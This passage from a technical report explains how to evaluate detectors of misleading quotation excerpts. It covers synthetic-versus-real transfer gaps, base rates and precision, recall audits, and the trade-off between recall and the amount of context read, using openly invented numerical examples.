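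Using the original source is more practical for detecting misleading excerpts than for most fact-checking. Glockner and colleagues found that for 49 of 75 claims, fact-checkers had to know which source the claimant had relied on before they could refute the claim. A program often can't identify that source from the claim's content, but it can usually find the source of a reasonably long quotation from the quoted text.

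The verdict can also leak through the claim. A curator who has just read that a quotation is outrageous may write an outrageous claim to go with it, so someone who has seen only the article or post that used the quotation should write the claim.

### Famous cases and lost originals

The answer to a famous case may be in a model's training data. The pages about Adams and Gore print the quotation beside its context and an explanation, and many models were probably trained on them. PolitiFact-Hidden's test claims date from 2020 to 2025 and are separate by date from its own training claims, but some may still be in the training data of GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024.

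An excerpt-only baseline built on the same model as the detector can show when the detector may be relying on memory. Using cases newer than the model avoids the problem. If there are too few, curators can disguise old cases by changing the names and details while keeping the structure. For example, Gore's passage might become an invented minister's remarks about a rare moss and a heart drug. If recall is much lower on the disguised cases than on the originals, memory probably accounts for part of the original score.

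Originals can also become unavailable when people delete posts or websites close, and some speeches never had a transcript. Even printed sources take effort to find. TalkOrigins Archive thanks one volunteer for replying to 29 of the quotations, many of them difficult to trace. The curator should save a dated copy of the source, and of the page that used the excerpt, as soon as a case enters the dataset. If copyright prevents sharing the copy, the dataset can give the excerpt's exact position and a digital fingerprint of the text, so other evaluators can confirm they have the same version.

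Sometimes only the fact-checker's extract from the source survives. Such a case can still test whether a detector can interpret the context it is given, but evaluators should exclude it from measurements of how much text the detector has to process.

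## Do results on synthetic cases carry over to real ones?

Misleading excerpts are easier to make than to collect, so developers will tune most detectors on synthetic cases, but editors will use them on real ones. The transfer gap is the performance a detector loses when it moves from synthetic cases to real ones. If a detector catches 85% of synthetic misleading excerpts and 55% of real ones at the same false-alarm rate, the gap is 30 percentage points of recall.

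No published study seems to have measured how much the performance of misleading-excerpt detectors differs between synthetic and real cases. The closest figures come from work on faulty summaries and on photographs with the wrong captions.

### Measuring the gap

Evaluators need a synthetic set and a real set, each with one part for tuning and another for testing. PolitiFact-Hidden can't serve as the real set, because its half-truths need not quote anyone. Tuning may mean training a model, or only choosing a prompt. Evaluators tune one copy of the detector on each kind of case and test both copies on both kinds. These results are invented:

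| | Recall on synthetic cases | Recall on real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on synthetic cases | 85% | 55% |
| Tuned on real cases | 70% | 65% |

The top row shows a 30-point gap between synthetic and real cases. The right-hand column shows that tuning on real cases would close 10 points of that gap. The detector would still miss about a third of the real cases, either because they are harder or because there were too few to tune on. Evaluators need the second row to tell whether collecting more real cases would help.

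Evaluators should measure all four figures at the same false-alarm rate. Many detectors can produce a score, such as how far the estimated probability of support falls when the context is added. Evaluators can choose a cut-off on this score for each test set so that the detector flags, say, 10% of the harmless excerpts. They should also report recall and the false-alarm rate using the cut-off from the synthetic set, since an editor may have no labelled cases for choosing a new one.

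In their news-preview study, Li and colleagues trained two copies of a small model. They trained one on labels, explanations, and descriptions of what a reader would gather from the preview and from the article, and the other on labels alone. The first caught 88% of misleading previews and the second 75%, which they take as a sign that labels alone encourage a model to rely on superficial patterns. But the first also flagged 16% of harmless previews, compared with 7% for the second, so some or all of its advantage could come from a lower threshold for flagging.

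### Separating a change of mix from a loss of skill

Even at a fixed false-alarm rate, the raw gap can mislead if the two sets contain different omissions. In this invented example, most synthetic cases drop a qualifier, while most real ones leave out background:

| Type of omission | Share of synthetic cases | Share of real cases | Recall, synthetic | Recall, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifier in the same sentence | 60% | 20% | 90% | 85% |
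| Attribution | 30% | 20% | 80% | 70% |
| Background elsewhere in the source | 10% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| All types | 100% | 100% | 82% | 49% |

Overall recall falls by 33 points, although it falls by no more than 10 for any one type. To separate the two effects, evaluators can work out what the synthetic recall would have been with the real mix:

0.2 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 58%

The drop from 82% to 58% comes from the change of mix, and the drop from 58% to 49% is a loss of skill on omissions of the same type. In general, if w is the share of each type and r is the recall on it,

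gap = Σ (w_synthetic − w_real) × r_synthetic + Σ w_real × (r_synthetic − r_real)

The first sum is the effect of the mix, which a developer can correct by generating more cases with missing background. The second is the loss of skill, which needs a different remedy because it means that synthetic cases of a given type are easier than real ones.

The split between mix and skill depends somewhat on the order of the calculation. If the synthetic mix is applied to the real recall figures, the mix accounts for 26 points and skill for 7. Small samples are a bigger problem. If a detector catches 6 of 20 real cases of one type, its true recall on that type could plausibly be from about 15% to 52%. Reweighting also can't help with a type that the synthetic set lacks.

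Subject and length can distort the comparison too. Evaluators could divide the cases by subject and length as well as type, but many groups would be empty. Making the synthetic cases from the same documents as the real ones may work better. If a campaigner has misquoted a speech, for example, a generator can delete a qualifier from another sentence of that speech, so that the speaker, subject and length stay the same.

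### Why real cases may be harder

A typical synthetic cut removes one phrase, and the detector finds that phrase right next to the excerpt in the source. In a real case, the text that corrects the misleading impression may come much later. The correction may also depend on what the audience already knows or will infer, and then there may be no missing words to restore.

One headline in Li and colleagues' study says that the Ugandan activist David Kato was murdered after he won an injunction against a newspaper that had been naming gay people. Many readers will conclude that he was killed for his activism. The article reports that the police blamed a personal dispute, which other activists doubted. A generator that only deletes words would not produce this case.

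It could also make the detector fail at the first step. "After" does not entail "because", so a strict local check would reject the claim that the injunction led to the murder. The detector would then treat the headline as an ordinary bad citation and never flag it as misleading. Synthetic cases rarely test this, because their makers write claims that the shortened text plainly supports.

Another preview, for an article about a failed coup, shows Turkish soldiers standing guard in an Istanbul square. Some annotators called it misleading because they thought it suggested routine security, while others connected it with the coup and didn't find it misleading. The label for such a case depends on how much the imagined reader knows about the news.

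### Which omissions people make

Reweighting requires knowing how common each type of omission is in real cases, and three studies give partial evidence about this. Li and colleagues had a language model assign a main cause to each of the 500 misleading previews in their test set. Missing background and conditions accounted for about two-thirds (67% in the main text, but 323 of 500, or about 65%, in the appendix). The other categories were misleading scale, missing viewpoints, misleading causes or timing, and a catch-all for the rest.

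This is good evidence that deleting hedges alone would give the wrong mix of cases for news previews. But the most common category is very broad, covering earlier events, key people and later outcomes as well as conditions. Li and colleagues also discarded simple announcements and kept only stories that raised questions such as why something happened. This probably increased the share with missing background.

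The missing information was often short. When GPT-5 rewrote the 500 headlines with at most three extra words each, 78% of the previews were no longer misleading, according to the study's automatic judge. A synthetic set could therefore use short omissions and still be realistic, as long as some of the missing text comes from far away in the source.

*Reasoning About the Unsaid* sorts omissions into eight types, which a language model proposed by summarising batches of 25 articles and then merging similar categories:

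| Type | What the article leaves out |
|---|---|
| Contextual | Background to an event or statement |
| Complexity | Details of a complicated issue |
| Comparative | Figures that would put a statistic in proportion |
| Impact | Likely consequences |
| Accountability | Who is responsible |
| Severity | How serious the situation is |
| Stakeholder | Other viewpoints and public reactions |
| Political context | Political circumstances or motives |

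Misinformation left out responsibility and severity less often than real news did, perhaps because blame and alarm are part of its appeal. These categories would be a useful checklist for designing a generator, but the published comparison doesn't show how much weight to give each one. It uses standardised scores, which show where a type of omission is relatively common but not what share of omissions it makes up.

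It is also somewhat unclear what the types describe. OmiGraph, the paper's detector, looks for omissions by comparing an article with other recent reports, and its prompt describes omissions to the language model as intentional. For a routine notice about a power line inspection, the model generated a claim that the company had left out news of supply shortages to avoid worrying people, an omission that would not make an excerpt misleading.

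In OmiGraph, adding omissions found in other reports raised a BERT misinformation detector's F1 from 0.711 to 0.753 on English articles. F1 reached 0.742 when a language model invented the omissions instead, using the eight types as a guide. A better score therefore doesn't show that a detector has found what an author actually left out.

The third study, by Yi, classifies 2,052 fact-checked messages by how they mislead. Unsupported inference accounts for 24.8%, exaggeration for 22.8% and omission for 17.6%, and the rest are fabrication, wrong context or misattribution. These categories don't match a generator's either. For instance, deleting "probably" could count as exaggeration, because Yi's definition includes overstated certainty, while deleting a condition would probably count as omission. The messages also came from fact-checkers, who prefer prominent claims.

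The five models that recovered readers' likely conclusions so well in this study were much worse at identifying the mechanism. Their macro-F1 across the mechanisms ranged from 0.170 to 0.520. On omission alone, F1 ranged from 0.090 for Gemma-4-12B to 0.463 for Claude Fable 5. The scores for conclusions and mechanisms use different scales, so the size of the difference means little. Its direction makes sense, because what was omitted is by definition absent from the message, and the models saw little besides the message.

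A detector that reads the source would have information these models lacked, so their low scores don't predict its recall. The scores do suggest that a model may be able to infer the claim behind a real quotation but not tell what is missing. The dataset can't measure false alarms well, because only 63 of its messages were not misleading.

### Synthetic and real errors in summaries

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) directly measured a gap in transfer from synthetic errors to real ones. They trained models to recognise factual errors in news summaries, using synthetic errors made in two ways. The first method altered correct summaries by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by adding "not". The second used a model to paraphrase correct summaries and kept the tenth-ranked paraphrase, which was more likely to contain a mistake.

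The test summaries came from real summarising systems, and people had checked them for errors. On CNN/Daily Mail, a collection whose summaries stay close to the articles' wording, accuracy was over 90% on new synthetic errors but between 64% and 77% on real ones. On XSum, whose one-sentence summaries reword the articles much more freely, accuracy on real errors was between 51% and 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

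The XSum result provides little evidence about excerpts. Goyal and Durrett found that 60% of one leading system's errors there added information that wasn't in the article, which an exact excerpt can't do. The CNN/Daily Mail errors are more like those in misleading excerpts, because most arose when a system shortened or merged sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. Joining fragments of a quotation can cause the same kind of error, so the gap of at least 13 points on CNN/Daily Mail is the more relevant figure.

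Training on real errors did not fully solve the problem. Models trained on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries reached up to 78.7% on XSum but at most 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, where models trained on synthetic errors had done better. Similarly, a detector trained on real quotations from disputes about evolution might do poorly on company reports, and synthetic cuts made in company reports might be better training data for that task.

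The synthetic scores were also a poor guide to progress during training. On CNN/Daily Mail, accuracy on new synthetic errors stayed steady while accuracy on real ones fluctuated widely, so a developer could not have used the synthetic score alone to choose the best version. Detectors built on current models may differ, because a model that works from a prompt alone was not trained on a particular generator's errors, though its developer can still choose a prompt that happens to suit them.

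### Synthetic and real mismatches between photographs and captions

NewsCLIPpings, which *TRUST-VL* (2025) describes as the largest synthetic benchmark for images used out of context, pairs news captions with similar photographs from other events. Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) later built *VERITE*, a benchmark of real cases. They took 338 photographs from fact-checks by Snopes and Reuters, each with a true caption and the misleading one that had circulated. They also searched for a misleading photograph for most of the true captions. For example, they paired a caption about a collapsed railway bridge in Russia with a picture of one in Chile.

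A later paper by much the same team, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity over Factuality*, compares detectors on both benchmarks after training on NewsCLIPpings. These are the accuracies for telling true pairs from out-of-context ones:

| Detector | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE |
|---|---|---|
| AITR | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| RED-DOT | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| MUSE-MLP | 90.0% | 80.6% |

The gaps are between 9 and 13 points, and they probably understate the loss on real cases. The researchers used part of VERITE to choose the best version of each detector. More importantly, researchers made VERITE's out-of-context pairs by finding a new photograph, much as NewsCLIPpings does. The paper reports that performance drops on the misleading captions that people had actually circulated.

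MUSE-MLP also shows that a shortcut can carry over to real cases. It uses only six measures of similarity between the photograph, the caption and the closest matches on the web, and doesn't check whether the caption is true. Because NewsCLIPpings draws on major news sites, a search for a true pair often finds the same photograph and caption again. MUSE-MLP keeps much of this advantage on VERITE. A text detector that flagged any excerpt followed by "however" might also transfer well, since real authors use the word too, but it would miss misleading excerpts whose correction came without that word.

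An earlier result in the VERITE paper looks much worse. A detector trained on part of NewsCLIPpings scored 84.3% on similar synthetic pairs and 52.6% on COSMOS, a set of 1,700 pairs whose misleading half comes from Snopes. But many COSMOS captions are false, while every NewsCLIPpings caption is true of some event. In a sample of 200 COSMOS pairs, 41% were false claims with only loosely related pictures. This difference could explain much of the drop, but we can't tell how much without results for each type of pair.

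Real test sets can contain shortcuts as well. On COSMOS, a detector given only the captions scored 72.6%, while one trained on the same data but given both captions and photographs scored 61.8%. Papadopoulos and colleagues designed VERITE to prevent this by using the same photographs and captions in both true and misleading pairs, and by removing giveaway words such as "allegedly". Evaluators should therefore run the excerpt-only baseline on real quotations too.

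These figures apply to text excerpts only by analogy. A photograph and its caption come from different places, and checking them usually requires a web search, whereas the correction to a misleading excerpt is in the text it was taken from. The image studies are more useful for showing how a comparison between synthetic and real cases can go wrong than for predicting the size of the gap for excerpts.

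### What synthetic cases do better

We know exactly what a generator removed to make a synthetic case, but the labels on more realistic cases can be less certain. For the VERITE paper, the researchers also matched news photographs with misleading captions that people had written on Reddit. Adding these pairs to the training data raised accuracy on VERITE by 9.2%. But when they checked 100 of the pairs, only about 73% were misleading in the intended way, and 6% were accidentally correct, such as a photograph of firefighters near a fire with the caption "Firemen battling a blaze".

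Synthetic cases also allow controlled comparisons. An evaluator can put the same condition 10, 200 or 2,000 words after the same excerpt and measure how recall changes with distance. An archive of real cases might have only a few at each distance, and those would also differ in subject, author and difficulty.

Knowing where the missing text belongs lets evaluators check whether a detector changed its verdict for the right reason. It may also help with training. When Goyal and Durrett trained a model on which words in the XSum summaries were wrong, its accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 70.9% for a version trained only on which summaries contained an error. Annotators have to mark such details by hand in real cases, while a generator can record them automatically.

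A model trained on deletions may learn mainly about deletions. Atanasova and colleagues' method helped far more on their own test, SufficientFacts, than on ordinary fact-checking, where missing evidence may matter less. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) advise against training and evaluating only on algorithmically created sets. A reasonable compromise is to develop a detector mostly on synthetic cases, then use some real cases to choose the cut-off and others for the final test.

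Poor results on synthetic cases are more informative about performance on real ones than good results are. A detector that restores every deleted "probably" may still fail on a real speech. But if it misses a condition at the end of the quoted sentence, such as "if lorry traffic doubles", it is unlikely to catch one that is pages away.

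## False alarms when misleading excerpts are rare

Half the excerpts in a test set may be misleading, but the share is far smaller among the ordinary quotations an editor checks. The detector's precision can therefore be much lower than in testing, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Of all the excerpts in an audit, a share br is misleading and flagged, and a share (1 − b)f is harmless and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

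precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a publisher uses a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate to audit 10,000 excerpts, 2% of which are misleading. The detector flags 180 of the 200 misleading excerpts and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Of the 670 flags, 180 are correct, so precision is about 27%. On a balanced set of the same size, the detector would flag 4,500 misleading excerpts and 250 harmless ones, and precision would be about 95%.

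Half of all flags are right when br equals (1 − b)f. At a 2% base rate and 90% recall, this requires a false-alarm rate of

f = br / (1 − b) = 0.018 / 0.98 ≈ 1.8%

The table gives the results for other base rates, with recall still at 90%:

| Base rate | Precision, 5% false-alarm rate | Precision, 1% false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate at which half of flags are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
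| 10% | 67% | 91% | 10% |
| 2% | 27% | 65% | 1.8% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 15% | 0.18% |

At a 2% base rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, even perfect recall would raise the detector's precision only from 27% to 29%. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because this detector classifies about 95% of excerpts correctly, while one that never flags anything classifies about 98% correctly.

Precision of 27% may still be useful to an editor, who would read about four flagged excerpts to find a misleading one, compared with 50 excerpts chosen at random. The same precision would be unacceptable if the publisher rejected every flagged quotation automatically, since most of the writers affected would have quoted fairly. At the same base rate, the news-preview model from Li and colleagues' study would have a precision of about 15%, and the version that reasoned at length only about 4%.

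A small test set can't show that a detector meets the 1.8% target. A detector that flags none of 100 harmless excerpts could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1.8% with 95% confidence takes about 160 harmless excerpts with no false alarms. These should be a random sample of ordinary excerpts. Matched controls resemble misleading excerpts by design, so a detector will probably flag them more often than ordinary ones.

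### How often citations misrepresent their sources

The 2% in the example is an assumption, because no study seems to have measured how often excerpts in ordinary writing are misleading. The largest body of related evidence concerns medical journals. Researchers in this field use "quotation" for any statement that cites a source, including a paraphrase, and "quotation error" for one that the source doesn't support.

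Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies of such errors. The same two researchers extended the analysis to 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025). In between, Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, recalculated the rate from 15 studies with more uniform definitions. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

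| Analysis | All errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 25.4% (19.5–32.4) | 11.9% (8.4–16.6) |
| Mogull, 2017 | 14.5% (10.5–18.6) | About 9% |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 16.9% (14.1–20.0) | 8.0% (6.4–10.0) |

The fall from 25.4% to 16.9% comes mainly from a change in the denominator, so it doesn't mean that authors became more careful. Many of the original studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, but a paper cites each reference about 1.56 times on average. The 2025 analysis divides by the number of quotations instead, and with this change the 28 older studies give 17.0%.

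Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations for 22 of the 46 studies. Those 22 studies had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the rest, and the estimates could account for most of the difference. If researchers in some of those studies checked only one quotation per reference, the estimates would make their error rates too low.

Rates in individual studies also vary widely around these averages. In the 2025 analysis, the 95% prediction interval is 5% to 46% for all errors and 2% to 26% for major ones. These intervals are estimates of where the result of a new study would fall, so a publisher can't assume its own rate is close to 17%.

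A major error usually means that the source doesn't support the statement at all. For example, authors stated that immediate memory remains intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. No excerpt from those sources would have seemed to support the statement, so a detector would treat it as an ordinary bad citation. Minor errors include writing "42 patients" for 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also count indirect citations as errors, such as citing a review instead of the original research, even if the statement is correct. Mogull excludes these where the data allow.

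Errors classed as minor can include cuts that would make an excerpt misleading. Mogull gives the example of a paper that reported no association between a form of vitamin A in the blood and later cancer. The cited study had found only that there was no association with *breast* cancer, which leaves open whether the vitamin is linked to other cancers. The rate of misleading excerpts could therefore be higher than the rate of major errors, while the rate of all errors includes many faults of other kinds.

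Using the wrong base rate would badly distort a publisher's expectations. With the 8.0% rate for major errors, it would expect 61% of the example detector's flags to be right. The closest count of actual misleading excerpts comes from Worledge and colleagues' sample of GPT-4's quotations, where the rate was about 0.2%. At that rate, about 3% of flags would be right. The sample contained only three cases, so the true rate for that system could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.6%, and the rate may be much higher among people who quote to win an argument.

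### Exact quotations in clinical answers

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied exact quotations, which are closer to excerpts than the reworded statements in medical journals are. They gave 14 language models 222 synthetic questions about four clinical guidelines and told the models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked whether the quoted words were in the guideline. Another model then judged how much of the claim the quotation supported.

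The results depend heavily on what counts as support. The strict measure requires a claim's quotations to support every point in it, and the share of quoted claims that passed ranged from 33.8% to 79.0% across models. The lenient measure also accepts partial support, and the share that passed ranged from 83.1% to 100%. For Claude Opus 5, 37.8% passed the strict measure and 99.7% passed the lenient one.

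Most of the shortfall came from details the quotation didn't cover. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the advice and the dose but didn't include the 12-week start. The missing support was often elsewhere in the guideline sections the model had read. When a judge searched those sections, the share of all Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

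The failures on the strict measure are therefore mostly quotations that are too short to support the claim without their context. Misleading excerpts appear to support the claim only when read out of context, so they would be among the quotations that passed. The judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotations, and nobody then compared the passing quotations with their context, so the study can't show how many of them were misleading.

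A few failures look more like dropped qualifiers. The judge found 40 claims in which Claude Opus 5 overstated the strength of a recommendation and nine in which it widened the group of patients. In these cases the claim goes beyond the quotation itself, so a check that compares only the two can catch the fault.

An excerpt can only mislead if it seems to support the claim, so anyone reporting a base rate has to specify how strict the local check is. Of Claude Opus 5's 645 quoted claims, 244 could involve a misleading excerpt under the strict measure and 643 could under the lenient one. The judge's verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators on 70 cases (Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 and 0.81), although both annotators were among the paper's authors.

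### Can models find quotation errors?

*Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* tests detection on two datasets. One has 1,182 scientific claims from SCIFACT, each with the abstract of a cited paper. The other, NealSmith, has 222 citations from real papers. For each item, a model classifies the cited paper as supporting the statement, contradicting it or doing neither.

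The researchers gave some models only instructions or a few examples and trained others on the task. Before this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "support" for 87% of the SCIFACT items, often because the claim and abstract only shared a topic. After training, its macro-F1 was 87.4% with the abstracts, compared with 84.9% for the best model not trained on the task.

The results on NealSmith were much worse. The best language model, again the trained Qwen, reached 50.7%, while SciBERT, an older and much smaller model trained on scientific text, reached 53.2%. No model scored above 30% on the "contradict" class. More text didn't reliably help. One model's macro-F1 fell from 38.1% with the abstract and ten related sentences from the paper to 35.1% with the full paper.

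The "contradict" score is hard to interpret because the researchers put citations that the source partly supports in the same class as those it contradicts. A model that answered "support" for a citation with a small inaccuracy would count as wrong. The dataset also covers every kind of quotation error, so its labels cannot be used to measure the base rate of misleading excerpts or a detector's recall on them.

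F1 also depends on the base rate, which makes scores from different datasets difficult to compare. The detector in the publisher example has an F1 of 0.92 on the balanced set and 0.41 when 2% of excerpts are misleading, although its recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both cases. Evaluators should therefore report those two rates separately, so that a publisher can calculate precision for its own base rate.

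### Auditing when most excerpts are harmless

Measuring recall in real use requires looking for the misleading excerpts that the detector didn't flag. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, addresses the same problem in searches for legal documents, where nobody can read everything that a search left out. The method carries over directly:

1. Divide the collection into flagged and unflagged excerpts.
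2. Draw a random sample from each group.
3. Have people label both samples after reading the full sources.
4. Multiply the share of misleading excerpts in each sample by the size of its group.

If N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged excerpts, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares that people found misleading in each sample, then

estimated recall = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀)

The labellers shouldn't know which excerpts the detector flagged. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI recommendations of products and films, acknowledges that showing an automatic judge's verdict on the labelling form may have biased labellers towards agreeing with it.

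The weighting in the fourth step is essential. Suppose the publisher samples 500 of its 670 flagged excerpts and 500 of the 9,330 unflagged ones. People would typically find about 134 misleading excerpts in the first sample and one in the second. Without weighting, recall would seem to be 134 out of 135, or 99%. But the one miss in the sample represents about 19 misses in the whole collection, and the weighted estimate is about 91%, close to the true 90%.

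Finding one more or one fewer miss changes estimated recall considerably. Suppose people check all 670 flags, as an editor might do anyway, and a sample of 500 unflagged excerpts. If they find no misses, estimated recall is 100%. With one miss it is 91%, with two 83% and with three 76%. There is about a one in three chance that the sample contains none of the 20 misses, so a careful auditor could easily report perfect recall. Webber warns that this gives people who evaluate their own systems an incentive to keep the sample small.

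Small samples also tend to overestimate recall. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%, but the average estimate from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents is 31%. The unretrieved sample should contain about three relevant documents. If it contains only one, estimated recall rises to about 50%, whereas if it contains five, the estimate falls only to about 17%.

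The table shows how many unflagged excerpts the publisher would have to check for a useful interval. It assumes that people check all the flags and find misses in the sample at close to the true rate:

| Unflagged excerpts checked | Misses found | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 91% | 64% to 99% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 91% | 74% to 98% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 91% | 80% to 96% |
| 4,000 | 8 | 91% | 85% to 94% |

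Around 2,000 unflagged excerpts seems a reasonable minimum sample for this collection. With the 670 flagged excerpts, someone has to compare 2,670 excerpts with their full sources. Checking more flagged excerpts can't replace checking the unflagged ones, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the misses. At a lower base rate, the sample would have to be larger.

These intervals use exact limits on the number of misses, so they tend to be slightly too wide. Webber recommends a method that estimates a range of plausible counts for each group, draws many pairs of counts from those ranges, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting recall values. The common shortcut of taking the estimate plus or minus a margin often gives intervals that are too narrow or have the wrong shape.

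If the detector scores each excerpt, dividing the unflagged ones by score can help. Auditors can sample more heavily from those with scores just below the cutoff, where misses are probably more common, and weight each group separately. They still need a good sample of the lowest-scoring excerpts, because a detector can give a misleading excerpt a very low score.

Labelling mistakes matter more than usual in this sample. If the labellers wrongly call 0.5% of harmless excerpts misleading, they would add about ten false misses to the four real ones among 2,000 unflagged excerpts, and estimated recall would fall from 91% to 73%. A second person should therefore review every apparent miss, which is little work because there are so few.

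### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

A full audit is expensive, so a publisher with many titles may want to estimate each title's base rate from the share of excerpts that the detector flags. The raw share is a poor estimate. In the example, the detector flags 6.7% of excerpts although only 2% are misleading.

The Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978, corrects for this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by writing the flag rate as the sum of correct flags and false alarms. In the notation used here, with p for the flag rate:

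p = br + (1 − b)f

Solving for the base rate gives

b = (p − f) / (r − f)

With the example's figures, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or exactly 2%.

When misleading excerpts are rare, p and f are close together, so a small error in f has a large effect on the estimated base rate. If the true false-alarm rate is 4%, the same flag rate implies a base rate of 3.1%. If it is 6%, the base rate is 0.8%, and at 7% the formula gives a negative number. Even a test with 1,000 harmless excerpts and 50 false alarms leaves a plausible range for f of about 3.8% to 6.5%. The base rate could then be from about 0.2% to 3.4%, before allowing for uncertainty in recall. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected figure, and publishing the figure without the interval would be quite misleading.

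Corrections sometimes produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one set of corrections used only three labels to estimate how often the judge was right about recommendations outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model to decide whether two review comments make a similar point. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the paper sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the model matches fewer than 3.2% of pairs. This avoids negative rates, but a zero set this way doesn't show that no pairs are similar.

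The formula also can't correct for a detector that never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of automated customer transactions in which an AI judge reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. With a flag rate of zero, the corrected estimate is zero or less, whatever the judge's recall.

A different problem is that a weak detector makes the corrected estimate imprecise. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, focuses on the denominator, r − f, known as Youden's J. The variance of the corrected estimate grows in proportion to 1/J². J is 0.85 for the example detector, but only 0.2 for one with 50% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate. With a J of 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimated base rate by five points.

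Correcting scores with error rates from another setting can be worse than not correcting them. Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models in which a judge was more reliable on one model's answers than on the other's. When the difference in reliability was large, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates gave worse estimates than the judge's raw scores. In a test on biology questions, such a correction ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

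The same could happen to two newspapers. Suppose 2% of the excerpts in the first are misleading and 3% in the second, but the first newspaper's style causes a false-alarm rate of 6% instead of 5%. If the publisher uses 5% for both, the formula gives about 3.2% for the first and 3.0% for the second, which reverses their order. Using error rates from synthetic test cases could cause the same mistake, since a detector may do worse on real excerpts.

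Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, worked better with weak judges. It starts with the share of misleading excerpts in a random, human-labelled sample and adjusts this for the difference between the detector's flag rates in the sample and in the whole collection. Suppose people label 1,000 of the publisher's excerpts and find 2.5% misleading, and the detector flags 7.5% of that sample but 6.7% of the whole collection. The sample probably contains slightly too many misleading excerpts, so the method lowers the estimate to about 2.3%. The size of the adjustment also depends on how closely the detector's flags follow the human labels, and a useless detector would leave the estimate at 2.5%. The publisher needs a labelled sample from each newspaper, which costs more than reusing one set of error rates for all of them.

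## Measuring recall against the cost of reading more context

A detector that reads more of the source around each excerpt can catch more misleading excerpts, but it also costs more to run. Evaluators can show both effects by plotting recall against cost per excerpt, with one point for each amount of context, such as the full sentence, the neighbouring sentences, the section or the whole document.

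Recall needs to be measured at the same false-alarm rate, such as 5%, for every window length. Otherwise, a longer window could seem to improve recall when it had only made the detector flag more excerpts, whether or not they were misleading. As with synthetic and real test sets, this means choosing a separate cut-off for each window, using excerpts set aside for the purpose.

### What the window contains and what the model notices

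In a hypothetical test, 100 misleading excerpts come from documents of about 8,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes). The restoring text, the passage showing that the excerpt doesn't support its claim, is in the same sentence as the excerpt for 40 excerpts, within two sentences for 25 more, in the same section for 15 and elsewhere in the document for 12. For the other 8, it is outside the document, for instance in an appendix that the publisher issued as a separate file. The annotators read the appendix as part of the source, but the detector never receives it.

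Suppose the check catches 90% of the cases whose restoring text it sees, however long the window:

| Context | Source tokens read | Excerpts with restoring text in the window | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 30 | 40 | 36% |
| Two sentences either side | 150 | 65 | 58.5% |
| Section | 1,000 | 80 | 72% |
| Whole document | 8,000 | 92 | 82.8% |

If c(w) is the share of misleading excerpts whose restoring text is inside window w, and d(w) is the share of those that the check catches, then

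recall(w) = c(w) × d(w)

Given the full sentence, the detector misses 64 excerpts, 60 of them because the restoring text is outside the window. Even a perfect model would catch only the other four. Given the whole document, the detector misses about 17, about nine of them even though the restoring text is in the window. At that point, a developer has more to gain from a better model than from more text.

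If the dataset records where the restoring text is, evaluators can calculate c(w), the highest recall that each window allows, before running the detector. Dividing the measured recall by c(w) gives d(w).

A constant 90% is optimistic, because models may overlook more in a long text. If the check caught only 75% of the cases when reading the whole document, recall would be 69%, which is lower than when reading only the section, an eighth as much text. In this example, reading the whole document is the better choice only if d(w) stays above about 78%.

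The last step is also expensive because the detector has to read around harmless excerpts too. Suppose the publisher audits 10,000 excerpts, 2% of them misleading, and widens the window one step at a time:

| Window widened to | Extra tokens read | Extra misleading excerpts caught | Tokens per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
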